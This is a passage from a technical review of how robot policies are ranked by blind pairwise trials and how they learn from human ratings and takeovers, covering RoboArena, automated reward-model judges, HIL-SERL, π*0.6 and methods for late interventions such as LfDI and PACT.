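Comparisons also can't establish where success begins. If a rater prefers attempt A to attempt B, their scores could be 90 and 70, or 40 and 20. With a threshold of 50, both attempts succeed in the first case and both fail in the second. Human judges could show where success begins by labelling each attempt a success or a failure. The team collected such labels, partly to calibrate its reward models, but gives no figures for how well Gemini's verdicts matched them.

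## Side-by-side trials of robots in the real world

BASALT's organisers could put two agents in copies of the same Minecraft world. A real kitchen can't be copied, so the nearest equivalent for robots is to run both attempts in the same place, one straight after the other, and have one person judge them. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used trials of this kind at seven universities to rank robot policies.

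### Two unnamed policies, one task

Every site used the same equipment, a robot arm with a two-finger gripper on a movable table, with cameras on its wrist and beside it. A session has four steps:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the rater only their network addresses.
2. The rater arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as putting yellow ducks in a mug.
3. The robot attempts the task under one policy, the rater puts the objects back, and the robot attempts it under the other. Each attempt lasts until the robot finishes or time runs out.
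4. The rater gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy did better and writes down why.

The starting scenes only have to match within a pair, so the next pair can have a different room and task. Earlier benchmarks were designed to reproduce the same few tasks in every laboratory, and those tasks cover little of what a general-purpose policy might face.

Raters can request one comparison between their own policy and another for each comparison they run. Many raters therefore have a stake in the ranking, which is a good reason to hide the policies' names.

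The raters made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting rankings, Atreya and colleagues also had them run and score the other five policies on every task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 attempts. The policies' average progress scores across all attempts gave the reference ranking.

### Why unequal tasks distort a ranking

Plain Bradley–Terry ranking assumes every comparison takes place under the same conditions. But in RoboArena, one rater might ask the robot to put a cup on a plate, and another might ask it to fold a towel. If a task is so hard that both policies fail, or so easy that both succeed, the rater's choice is weak evidence of which policy is better. A policy may also be unusually good at one type of task.

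Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model. It sorts tasks into groups, called buckets, and gives each bucket a difficulty τ. Each policy has a general ability θ and, for each bucket, an offset ψ that makes it better or worse there than its general ability suggests. The probability that policy A solves a task in a given bucket is

*q*_A = 1 / (1 + e^(τ − θ_A − ψ_A))

The model treats a win for A as a case where A would solve the task and B wouldn't. Averaged over the buckets, each weighted by its expected share ν of the comparisons, the probability of a win is

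P(A beats B) = Σ ν × *q*_A × (1 − *q*_B)

Suppose A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0.

| Task | A solves it | B solves it | Only A solves it | Only B solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (τ = 0) | 73% | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Hard (τ = 4) | 5% | 2% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Hard, and B has an offset of 3 | 5% | 27% | 3.5% | 25.6% |

Without an offset, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B to be the only one that succeeds, however hard the task is. Difficulty changes how often only one succeeds, from half the time on the medium task to 6% of the time on the hard one. The offset in the last row reverses the result, as it would for a specialist.

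Suppose that raters must pick a winner and choose at random when both policies succeed or both fail. A then beats B in 62% of comparisons on medium tasks but only 51% on hard ones. A third policy, C, has an ability of 0.5 and beats B in 56% of comparisons on medium tasks. If A is compared with B only on hard tasks and C is compared with B only on medium ones, plain Bradley–Terry ranks C above A, although A is the better policy. Because RoboArena's server assigns policies at random, such imbalances should even out over many comparisons. They matter most for policies with few comparisons.

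The tasks have no bucket labels, so the model alternates between estimating how likely each comparison is to belong to each bucket and adjusting the abilities, offsets and difficulties to fit. With the default of 60 buckets and seven policies, it must estimate 420 offsets from 612 choices. A penalty on large offsets makes this workable, but no single offset can be very reliable.

### Testing the ranking

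The extended model came closest to the exhaustive ranking, ahead of plain Bradley–Terry and Elo. All three were clearly closer than a conventional evaluation, which ran each policy 44 times on 17 standard tasks. About 100 comparisons, or 200 attempts, were enough for a good ranking, while the conventional evaluation of seven policies took 308 attempts.

The test somewhat favoured RoboArena, though, because the exhaustive reference ranking came from the same scenes, tasks and raters as RoboArena's comparisons, while the conventional evaluation used its own. Atreya and colleagues found that averaging the progress scores from the compared pairs also did well, which is unsurprising because those scores made up two sevenths of the reference ranking.

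The exhaustive ranking also contains no preferences, so if raters preferred a policy for something the progress score leaves out, that preference would count as an error.

### When the same rater's preference and scores disagree

In 11% of comparisons, or about 67 of the 612, the rater's preference didn't match the progress scores. Either the rater gave both attempts the same score but preferred one, or preferred the attempt with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues published several examples with equal scores:

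| What both policies did | Why the rater preferred one |
|---|---|
| Completed a task that involved moving a mouse | It succeeded on the first try, while the other dropped the mouse too early and had to pick it up again |
| Almost solved the task | It moved decisively, while the other got there by chance after several attempts |
| Closed a drawer most of the way | It went straight for the drawer, while the other turned to some plastic food halfway through |
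| Took an object out of a bowl | It put the object on the table beside the bowl, which seemed more natural |
| Failed to put a cloth on a screwdriver | It left the cloth near a banana, while the other left it near neither object |

Raters score the furthest progress a policy made at any point, so dropping an object, such as the mouse, and picking it up again doesn't lower its score. By the same rule, a robot that puts a cup on a plate and then knocks it off could keep its full score.

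The cloth is a less convincing example, because a finer progress score might have picked up the difference. In all the published examples, the two attempts have equal scores, and Atreya and colleagues don't report how many of the 11% involved a preference for the lower-scoring attempt. Those cases would be more interesting, since some might be rater mistakes and others might involve damage or danger that outweighed the extra progress.

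A preference doesn't show how far each robot got, as a progress score does, but it can reflect speed, directness and anything else the rater cares about. Atreya and colleagues deliberately let the raters choose their own criteria. As with BASALT's overall ratings, a developer can't learn what to improve from the choice alone, so the team used a language model to condense the raters' written reasons into a report on each policy, with links to the recordings behind each claim.

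Preferences and scores can produce different rankings even when raters prefer the higher-scoring attempt in every comparison. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. One policy scores 100 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 70. Another always scores 80 or 90, for an average of 85. The first policy wins 70% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it first however much data there is.

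Badithela and colleagues call this ranking wrong. They argue that preferences are a poor substitute for performance when raters can observe it directly, which they can't do with the quality of a chatbot's answer. But the steady policy never finishes the task. Someone who wants the dishes put away might reasonably choose the robot that does it 70% of the time over the one that always leaves a few out. Averaging progress scores treats the last 15 points as worth no more than any other 15, and nobody asked the raters whether they agree. The 11% of mismatches also suggest that raters notice more than they record in the score.

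### Newer and larger rankings

RoboArena has grown since the 2025 paper. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 attempts as of July 17, 2026. Its public leaderboard now uses a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties but doesn't account for differences between tasks. Badithela and colleagues applied this method to 15 policies:

| Rank | Policy | Score | Average progress | Comparisons |
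|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dream-Zero | 1.23 ± 0.31 | 61% | 58 |
| 2 | π0.5 | 0.64 ± 0.14 | 48% | 564 |
| 3 | π0-FAST | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 46% | 739 |
| 4 | FB-195k | 0.43 ± 0.74 | 48% | 8 |

Excluding ties, the scores imply that Dream-Zero would beat π0.5 in about 64% of comparisons. FB-195k's fourth place is based on eight comparisons, so it means very little. RoboArena later withdrew some of the 15 policies from the leaderboard because they had too few evaluations.

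The order of the original seven isn't settled either. Six of them have average progress between 35% and 46%, and the seventh is far behind at 5%. When Badithela and colleagues applied the task-aware model to 2,450 attempts, a policy called PG-FSQ came first, but with 5,106 attempts π0-FAST did. Even with all the data, a statistical test that limits the chance of any wrong ordering to 10% couldn't separate three of the seven policies from one another or from π0-FAST. The test compares only average progress, so raters could still consistently prefer one of these policies for the way it moves.

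*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest project of this kind, collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites in September and October 2026, using four kinds of robot and up to 30 full-time operators. Five of the eight models tested were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The other three were general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra.

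These raters gave a preference, progress scores and written feedback, as in RoboArena, and also rated the difficulty of the task from 1 to 10. The main ranking uses only this difficulty rating and whether each policy succeeded. It calculates the chance of success with the formula from RoboArena's model, but gives every task its own difficulty and leaves out the offsets. The rating provides a first estimate of the difficulty, which the results can then change. Two successes suggest that the task was easier than its rating, and two failures suggest that it was harder, whereas a plain comparison would record both cases as ties. The ratings are essential because every comparison used a new task, and two attempts alone give little evidence of how hard it was. But the ratings aren't independent of the results if raters who have just watched two failures tend to call the task difficult.

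Ranking by success alone also loses information on hard tasks. Policies succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, but in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. At that rate, one policy succeeds and the other fails in fewer than 1% of comparisons, but a preference or a progress score can still rank two failed attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues compared progress in 901 pairs, the general-purpose model got further in 394, the vision-language-action model got further in 265, and the two tied in 242.

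Nguyen and colleagues also tested how to use robot time more efficiently. As in BASALT, they chose the pairs whose comparison should reduce uncertainty most. The ranking then reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, instead of the roughly 1,000 needed when pairs were spread evenly.

RoboArena's rankings may not hold for other robots. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of each task and ranked them on each robot. Agreement between the rankings was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each robot had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

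### Can an automated judge replace the rater?

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, gave RoboArena recordings to three reward models that score a video frame by frame:

- ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering them.
- GVL asks a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to analyse the frames and then score them.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training to predict progress on a task.

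For each pair of attempts at the same task, Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores and checked whether the attempt with the higher total also had the higher human progress score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right for 72–77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing an object. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s (%) for pouring or turning objects, and was 52–62% for using tools.

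The models mostly erred by scoring too high. In one recording, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In another, from the researchers' own laboratory, all three models gave high scores even though two robot arms lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl they had been instructed to avoid.

The test left out every pair with equal progress scores, so it didn't measure whether a model would rank a first-try success above a clumsy one. RoboArena collected preferences to capture that kind of judgement, which is probably harder. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

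An automated judge can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank policies well, because random errors cancel over many attempts. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a learned video simulator, starting from RoboArena's opening camera views, and used GPT-4o to score the results. The scores correlated with the human leaderboard at 0.989, with a rank correlation of 0.970.

Such figures need care, because one very weak policy can produce a high ordinary correlation by itself. Badithela and colleagues tried a different video simulator on RoboArena's original seven policies, using 40 scenes. The overall correlation with real progress was high, but among the six stronger policies it was only 0.05. RoboWorld's rank correlation is less sensitive to a single weak policy. Averaging also can't remove an error that always favours the same policy. If a judge overlooks spills, a policy that often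 spills things will be ranked too high however many attempts the judge scores.

*MESA* (2026) found that success rates in conventional simulation also ranked policies in broadly the same order as RoboArena's scores, with one pair swapped. But the researchers had retrained the policies on simulated data, because the versions trained on real robots succeeded too rarely in the simulator to be ranked.

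### The case for collecting bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues blame the generous scores on a lack of bad examples. People who train robots by imitation want good demonstrations, so they usually filter out failures or never publish them. Bad text is plentiful and easy to generate, but a robot has to carry out each failure in real time, and some failures cause damage.

To test this explanation, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions, summarised from the reasons RoboArena raters gave, barely helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up objects, where a failure is usually easy to see. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt.

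GVL, rather than a person, produced these moment-by-moment scores. The researchers had it score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then used the scores for the less-preferred attempt as the example. This method gets detailed feedback from a single human choice, but the scores can penalise the wrong moment even when their totals are in the right order. The failure examples came from the tasks used in the test, so the gains may be smaller on a new task.

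Tian and colleagues discuss several objections. General-purpose models are trained on many internet videos of accidents, but those videos seldom show robots or come with human judgements of what went wrong. A designer could instead write exact rules for good behaviour, but such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of ordinary tasks. The models might also fail because they receive no force or sound data, but Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these behaviours well without force sensors. This reply is weaker than it looks, because RoboArena's raters arranged the scenes themselves and could presumably see and hear more than the cameras recorded.

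Stronger evidence comes from Robometer, a vision-language reward model with about 4 billion parameters. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings they had collected from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts and RoboArena's episodes with their progress scores.

For a successful demonstration, the training target is simply the share of the video that has passed. In a video of eight frames, the fourth has a progress of 0.5. This doesn't work for a failure. If a robot drops a marker halfway to its holder, nobody knows what progress to assign to the frames that follow, but the attempt is clearly worse than one that succeeded. Robometer therefore also learns to pick the better of two recordings, and Liang and colleagues create the pairs automatically in three ways:

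- They pair a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- They pair recordings of two different tasks and give the instruction for only one of them.
- They play part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and pair it with the normal version.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order).

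| Training | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 66% |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 77% |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 82% |

RoboReward, the best earlier model in the test, reached 0.50. Failures seem to help, though adding them also gave the new model more data. The comparisons helped even more, and did so before the model had seen any real failures. This slightly weakens the argument for collecting bad behaviour, since good recordings alone provide part of the benefit.

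The better scores also trained better policies. Liang and colleagues started with a policy that completed a simple task in 20% of attempts. After at most 45 minutes of practice on a real robot, it succeeded in 85% when Robometer supplied the reward. With RoboReward it reached 55%, partly because that model often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts.

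None of this shows that Robometer shares RoboArena raters' preferences. Its training comparisons come from outcomes, instructions and reversed videos, and they never pair two attempts with equal progress scores. The training therefore doesn't directly capture a rater's preference for a fast success over a slow one.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 attempts, 70 of which had failed. Robometer scored 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini, on a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed failures against false alarms. Robometer can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips, and it may miss rare kinds of failure. Liang and colleagues haven't trained it to recognise dangerous situations, which would require people to label them.

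## Taking over the controls when a robot errs

RoboArena's raters judged each attempt after it ended. In an intervention, or takeover, a person takes control while the robot is still acting, which gives the robot a demonstration as well as a judgement.

Suppose a person is supervising a self-driving car, which begins to drift to the right at second 12. At second 14 the supervisor takes the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane, and lets go at second 17. A learning method can draw three conclusions:

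- The car was on a bad course just before the takeover.
- Steering left was better than what the car was about to do.
- The earlier driving was acceptable, because the supervisor let it continue.

The last conclusion is the weakest, because the supervisor may have been looking elsewhere or hoping that the car would correct itself. The takeover also doesn't show that the drift began at second 12, so a method that treats the lack of a takeover as approval may count part of the drift as good driving.

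A person who rewrites a faulty sentence in a chatbot's answer also supplies a criticism and a better version. But a robot's supervisor has to act in time, starting from whatever position the robot is already in.

### From DAgger to learning from timing

Researchers first used corrections of this kind to fix a weakness of imitation. A policy that has only copied demonstrations makes small errors, which take it into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot acts, an expert looks at some of the situations it reaches and says what they would have done, and the policy is then trained on these answers as well as the demonstrations.

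The robot usually doesn't carry out the expert's corrections. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that experts therefore get little feedback on their corrections, which may make them worse. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the expert take full control at any time and hand it back later. The robot then learns to copy what the expert did while in control.

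HG-DAgger learns only from what the expert does during a takeover. In 2020 Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also used the expert's decision about when to take over. They trained a cost function that assigns a high cost to situations just before a takeover and a low cost to those in which the expert left the robot alone. The policy learns to copy the expert and to avoid high-cost situations.

### HIL-SERL: practice between takeovers

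A robot that only copies corrections has no way to become faster or more precise than the person who gave them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with trial and error in a system called HIL-SERL. Training for each task goes as follows:

1. An operator records about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A network learns from these to recognise success.
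2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the network gives it a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.
4. The system keeps learning during practice. Half of each training batch comes from a store of human actions, and the other half from a store of everything that happened in practice.

Takeovers go into both stores, so they count for more than the robot's own steps. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. The human actions show where reward can be found, but the policy doesn't have to copy them. Later rewards count for less, which also favours finishing quickly.

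Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, giving both the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The table shows four of the tasks, with 100 test attempts for each method.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
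| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Mounting a timing belt on pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt on every task. HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 54% on the ten tasks with matched takeovers. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Operators took over from HIL-SERL less often as training went on, and eventually didn't need to at all. With HG-DAgger, the operators' share of the work didn't fall steadily.

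Luo and colleagues also tested what takeovers add to a robot's own practice. They removed the takeovers and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for the dashboard. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, but that movement takes about four seconds, which leaves little opportunity to take over. Fitting the dashboard requires both arms to grasp the part, lift it and line up several pins, so a robot practising alone may never earn the reward it needs to learn from.

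### How π\*0.6 credits each action

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for one task at a time. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a similar mixture of human data and practice to improve a vision-language-action model that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π\*0.6* how the model learned to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

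Operators took over from the robot in some of the practice episodes. Raters judged episodes on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined these judgements into one success label per episode. Raters did not say which actions had helped, so a second network, the value function, is used to identify them.

The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large penalty for failing. For a successful episode, the value at any moment is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The value function learns to predict this number from the camera images and the instruction, and to predict a very low value when an episode is heading for failure. To judge an action, the system looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement:

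advantage = reward during the 50 steps + V(afterwards) − V(now)

This is the same idea as the advantage in COACH, but there a person had to signal it with a button. Suppose a robot folding a shirt is expected to finish in 1,000 steps, so V(now) is −1,000. The researchers rescale these values to between −1 and 0, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in steps.

| What happens in the next second | V(afterwards) | Advantage |
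|---|---|---|
| The robot folds a sleeve unusually fast | −900 | −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50 |
| It works at the expected pace | −950 | −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0 |
| It drops the shirt | −1,400 | −50 − 1,400 + 1,000 = −450 |

All three could happen in one successful episode. The value function separates them because episodes with a drop usually take longer or fail.

The system then sets a threshold, usually so that about 40% of the robot's practice is labelled "positive" and the rest "negative". During training, the policy receives the label as an extra input and learns to reproduce the actions that go with it. When the robot is put to work, the label is set to "positive", so the policy imitates the better part of its experience. Training can therefore use poor attempts instead of discarding them.

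The system doesn't apply this test to human corrections. It labels every action in a takeover as positive, assuming that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't quite true. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts' corrections vary in quality, and takeovers do little to improve things like overall speed.

Takeovers might also bias the value function. If an operator rescues a hopeless attempt and finishes it in 500 steps, then in the recording the robot is 500 steps from success just before the takeover, although it might never have finished alone. This makes the mistake look less serious than it was. Episodes without takeovers would counteract this.

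### What the takeovers added

Adding data from the robot's own attempts improved performance on every task, but the mix of practice and corrections varied. Throughput in the table is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Episodes without takeovers | Episodes with takeovers | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by about 50% |
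| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | About doubled |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |

The failure rate also fell by about half for varied laundry and espresso. The finished system made espresso for 13 hours without a break and succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry.

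The T-shirt result shows the gain from practice alone, since the robot learned only from its own attempts and their success labels. It was the easiest task, though, and the robot already succeeded most of the time, so practice mainly made it faster. Operators did not take over in this task because they can hardly correct a robot that works about as fast as a person controlling it.

The other three tasks don't show how much the takeovers contributed, because no version was trained on the same attempts without them. The larger gains could come from the corrections or from the greater room for improvement. Amin and colleagues say that corrections fix large mistakes and practice refines the details. This fits the results, but they didn't test it separately.

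Another experiment can't count as evidence for practice alone, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people took over the controls. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to fail, and after two rounds of training it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this required no takeovers, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment.

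These results and HIL-SERL's failure on the dashboard suggest that takeovers matter most when a robot would rarely succeed without them. π\*0.6 started with enough skill to succeed on its own, while HIL-SERL's policies started with a few dozen demonstrations.

### Why a late rescue doesn't teach avoidance

Both systems depend on a person taking over at a useful moment. Zhu and colleagues studied what happens when the person is late, using a simple rule for when people step in. The supervisor is assumed to attach a cost *c* to each of the robot's steps and to take over at step *t* if the total for the recent past exceeds a threshold α:

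*c*_(t−w) + … + *c*_t > α

Here *w* is the number of earlier steps the supervisor takes into account. The threshold is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted or trusting one, though a single serious mistake can exceed even a high threshold.

Suppose a car drifts 10 centimetres further from the middle of its lane at each step and will leave the road at one metre. Each step has a cost of 1 for every 10 centimetres between the car and the middle of the lane, so the first step has a cost of 1, the second 2, and so on. With a threshold of 5, the supervisor takes over at step 3, when the total reaches 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Raising the threshold to 40 delays the takeover until step 9, when the total reaches 45.

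The first supervisor demonstrates a gentle correction from 30 centimetres off centre, while the second demonstrates hard braking and a sharp turn from 90 centimetres. A car that copies the second supervisor learns to recover at the edge of the road, but it has no human example of what to do at 50 centimetres while still heading outwards. The demonstration covers that spot only on the way back, when the car is pointing towards the middle. The car may therefore keep drifting to the edge and recovering there until somebody takes over earlier.

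Using the timing of the takeover, as Spencer and colleagues did, doesn't automatically solve this. Labelling only the last five steps before the late takeover as bad means the first four steps of the nine-step drift count as good, while labelling the last 30 as bad includes 21 steps of good driving. Zhu and colleagues tried counting everything outside a short window as good, and also tried counting everything inside a 30-step window as bad, but both worked poorly.

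Live button presses also come late, but designers can correct for this by shifting the recorded times earlier by a typical reaction time. A fixed shift doesn't work for takeovers, because the delay depends on how closely the supervisor is watching and how much they trust the robot. Zhu and colleagues saw supervisors notice a developing mistake, wait to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes take over too late to prevent a crash.

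### Asking how late the takeover was

In this study's remedy, called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), supervisors rate how late they intervened. They can do this after all the driving is over.

| Label | State of the car at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It had made a minor mistake |
| 2 | It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | Only an immediate takeover could save it |
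| 4 | It had crashed, or the supervisor couldn't prevent a crash |

These labels serve as thresholds, so the method can compare stretches of driving that nobody compared directly. If one stretch ended in a takeover with label 3, its total cost was above 3. If another passed without a takeover while the supervisor's threshold was 2, its total cost was at most 2, so the first stretch was worse. But a stretch that ended in a takeover with label 1 can't be compared with one that passed without a takeover under a threshold of 3, because the supervisor may have tolerated something worse under the higher threshold.

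A network learns a cost for each step from these comparisons by summing the costs over each stretch and applying the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips. It takes more than one comparison to show where a drift began. Many together can show it because good driving also appears in stretches without takeovers, while drifting recurs in those that end badly. The policy then learns to copy the supervisors' actions and to keep the learned cost low everywhere else.

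People supervised the car in three simulated driving tasks. The experiment partly staged their delays in taking over, because supervisors had a target level of tolerance that rose as the car improved. However, the labels recorded how late they actually took over. "Ended early" means the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: ended early |
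|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 130 | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Clip comparisons | 513 | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 24% | 40% |

LfDI also completed the roundabout most often, in 72% of attempts compared with 61% for HG-DAgger. At the intersection, all the methods succeeded about half the time, probably because other cars often crashed and blocked the road.

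The row for clip comparisons shows a direct test of takeovers against ranking. Zhu and colleagues collected as many comparisons as takeovers, about 2,200 for the highway, and chose the clips where the policy was most uncertain. The resulting policy also learned from the takeovers, so the comparisons were extra work, and it performed barely better than HG-DAgger. LfDI improved performance more with the same takeovers and one added label for each.

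Some of LfDI's lead on the highway came from recordings of the car driving unsupervised, in which every crash automatically received label 4. Without these recordings, 50% of its drives ended early, still far fewer than with the alternatives. The supervisors' own ratings also contributed, since 58% of drives ended early when the researchers used the target levels instead.

Zhu and colleagues varied the delay while keeping everything else the same, which none of these driving tests did. They used a simulated humanoid that people find too hard to control, with a program as the expert. When trained on equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. The clearest evidence that robots learn less from late takeovers therefore comes from a simulated expert, whose delays followed the threshold rule exactly.

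On the humanoid's long-delay data, LfDI scored 3,863 and clip comparisons scored 3,739. Both scores varied by more than 300 between runs, so this test doesn't establish that LfDI is better.

### Taking back credit for a rescued mistake

Learning by trial and error can make the problem of late takeovers worse. When a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the earlier steps get credit for the reward, including the mistake that made the rescue necessary. This would do little harm if the robot's predictions of reward were accurate, because a detour delays the reward and so lowers its value. But the predictions are rough early in training, and Luo and colleagues warned HIL-SERL users that long takeovers ending in success make those predictions too optimistic.

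*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method meant to remove this undeserved credit. PACT first trains a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. If estimated progress drops in the steps before a takeover, PACT treats the stretch from the start of the drop until progress recovers, or until the takeover if it doesn't, as a probable mistake.

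PACT then compares the predicted value of the action the robot proposed at the takeover with that of the action the person took. If the robot's action has the higher value, the prediction conflicts with the person's judgement, and PACT lowers the values in the faulty stretch. For a gap of 0.1 between the two values, the training target falls by 0.1 at the end of the stretch, by 0.022 in the middle and by 0.005 at the start. PACT also pushes the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's rejected one.

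Liu and colleagues tested PACT on five tasks with a real robot arm:

| | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Success on the hardest task, moving a part between pegs | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Share of training steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Average training time | 81 minutes | 63 minutes |

They also tested the method with parts removed on one task, inserting a block into a matching hole. After 30 minutes of training, the full version succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the correction to the values and 80% without the push towards the human action.

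The correction is strongest just before the takeover, because Liu and colleagues consider the evidence against earlier steps weaker. This emphasis is wrong when the supervisor takes over late. In the drifting car example, the first wrong step would get only 5% of the full correction, although lower values for the later steps would gradually affect the earlier ones. If the predictions already favour the human action, PACT changes none of the values, even if the value of the mistake is still too high.

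It is also hard to tell whether PACT's values are more accurate. In the faulty stretches, HIL-SERL's predictions were 0.02 to 0.11 above the reward the robot went on to collect, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below it. PACT's predictions were further off in four of the five tasks. But that reward included the benefit of the human rescue, so an accurate prediction for the robot on its own should be lower.

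*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed window of the robot's last ten actions before a takeover, instead of looking for drops in progress. It learns what a person would probably do in each situation and ranks those ten actions below that. The robot acts ten times a second, so the method misses any mistake that began more than a second before the takeover. People can also mark situations as unrecoverable, which gives the robot a direct warning that a ranking can't provide. On five real tasks, robots reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training.

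### A preference instead of an action to copy

PACT and ReF-HIL use takeovers to evaluate the steps that came before them. Other methods use both the rejected action and the human's action, so the robot learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies this to situations the robot never reached. The system predicts where a simulated car will go if it continues its current action for another second, and shows this path to the supervisor. If the path leads to a crash, the supervisor can take over early. That prevents the crash, but then nobody demonstrates what to do nearer to the obstacle.

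The method fills this gap with assumed preferences. If the car wanted to go straight and the supervisor steered left, the method assumes that steering left would also be better at each of the next four predicted positions. If the policy gives the human action a probability of *p*₁ and its own rejected action a probability of *p*₂, the predicted chance of preferring the human action is

1 / (1 + (*p*₂/*p*₁)^β)

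where β sets how strongly the ratio counts. Training raises this chance, as it does for a rater's choice in a Bradley–Terry comparison, but without a separate reward model.

The assumption is less likely to hold for positions further ahead. Steering left may be right for the next half-second but send the car off the other side of the road after two seconds. In the tests, looking four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

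With a human supervisor, the trained car completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for the best alternative. The supervisor controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% for that alternative. Cai and colleagues then used a simulated expert to test which parts of the method mattered:

| What the policy learned from | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Imitation of takeovers and preferences at predicted positions | 81% |
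| Imitation of takeovers alone | 42% |
| Copying the human action at predicted positions, without the rejected action | 36% |
| Preferences alone | 4% |

Adding preferences to plain imitation therefore nearly doubled its success rate, but preferences alone were almost useless. Copying the human action in more positions didn't help, so the improvement depended on knowing which action the expert had rejected. All these tests took place in simulation.

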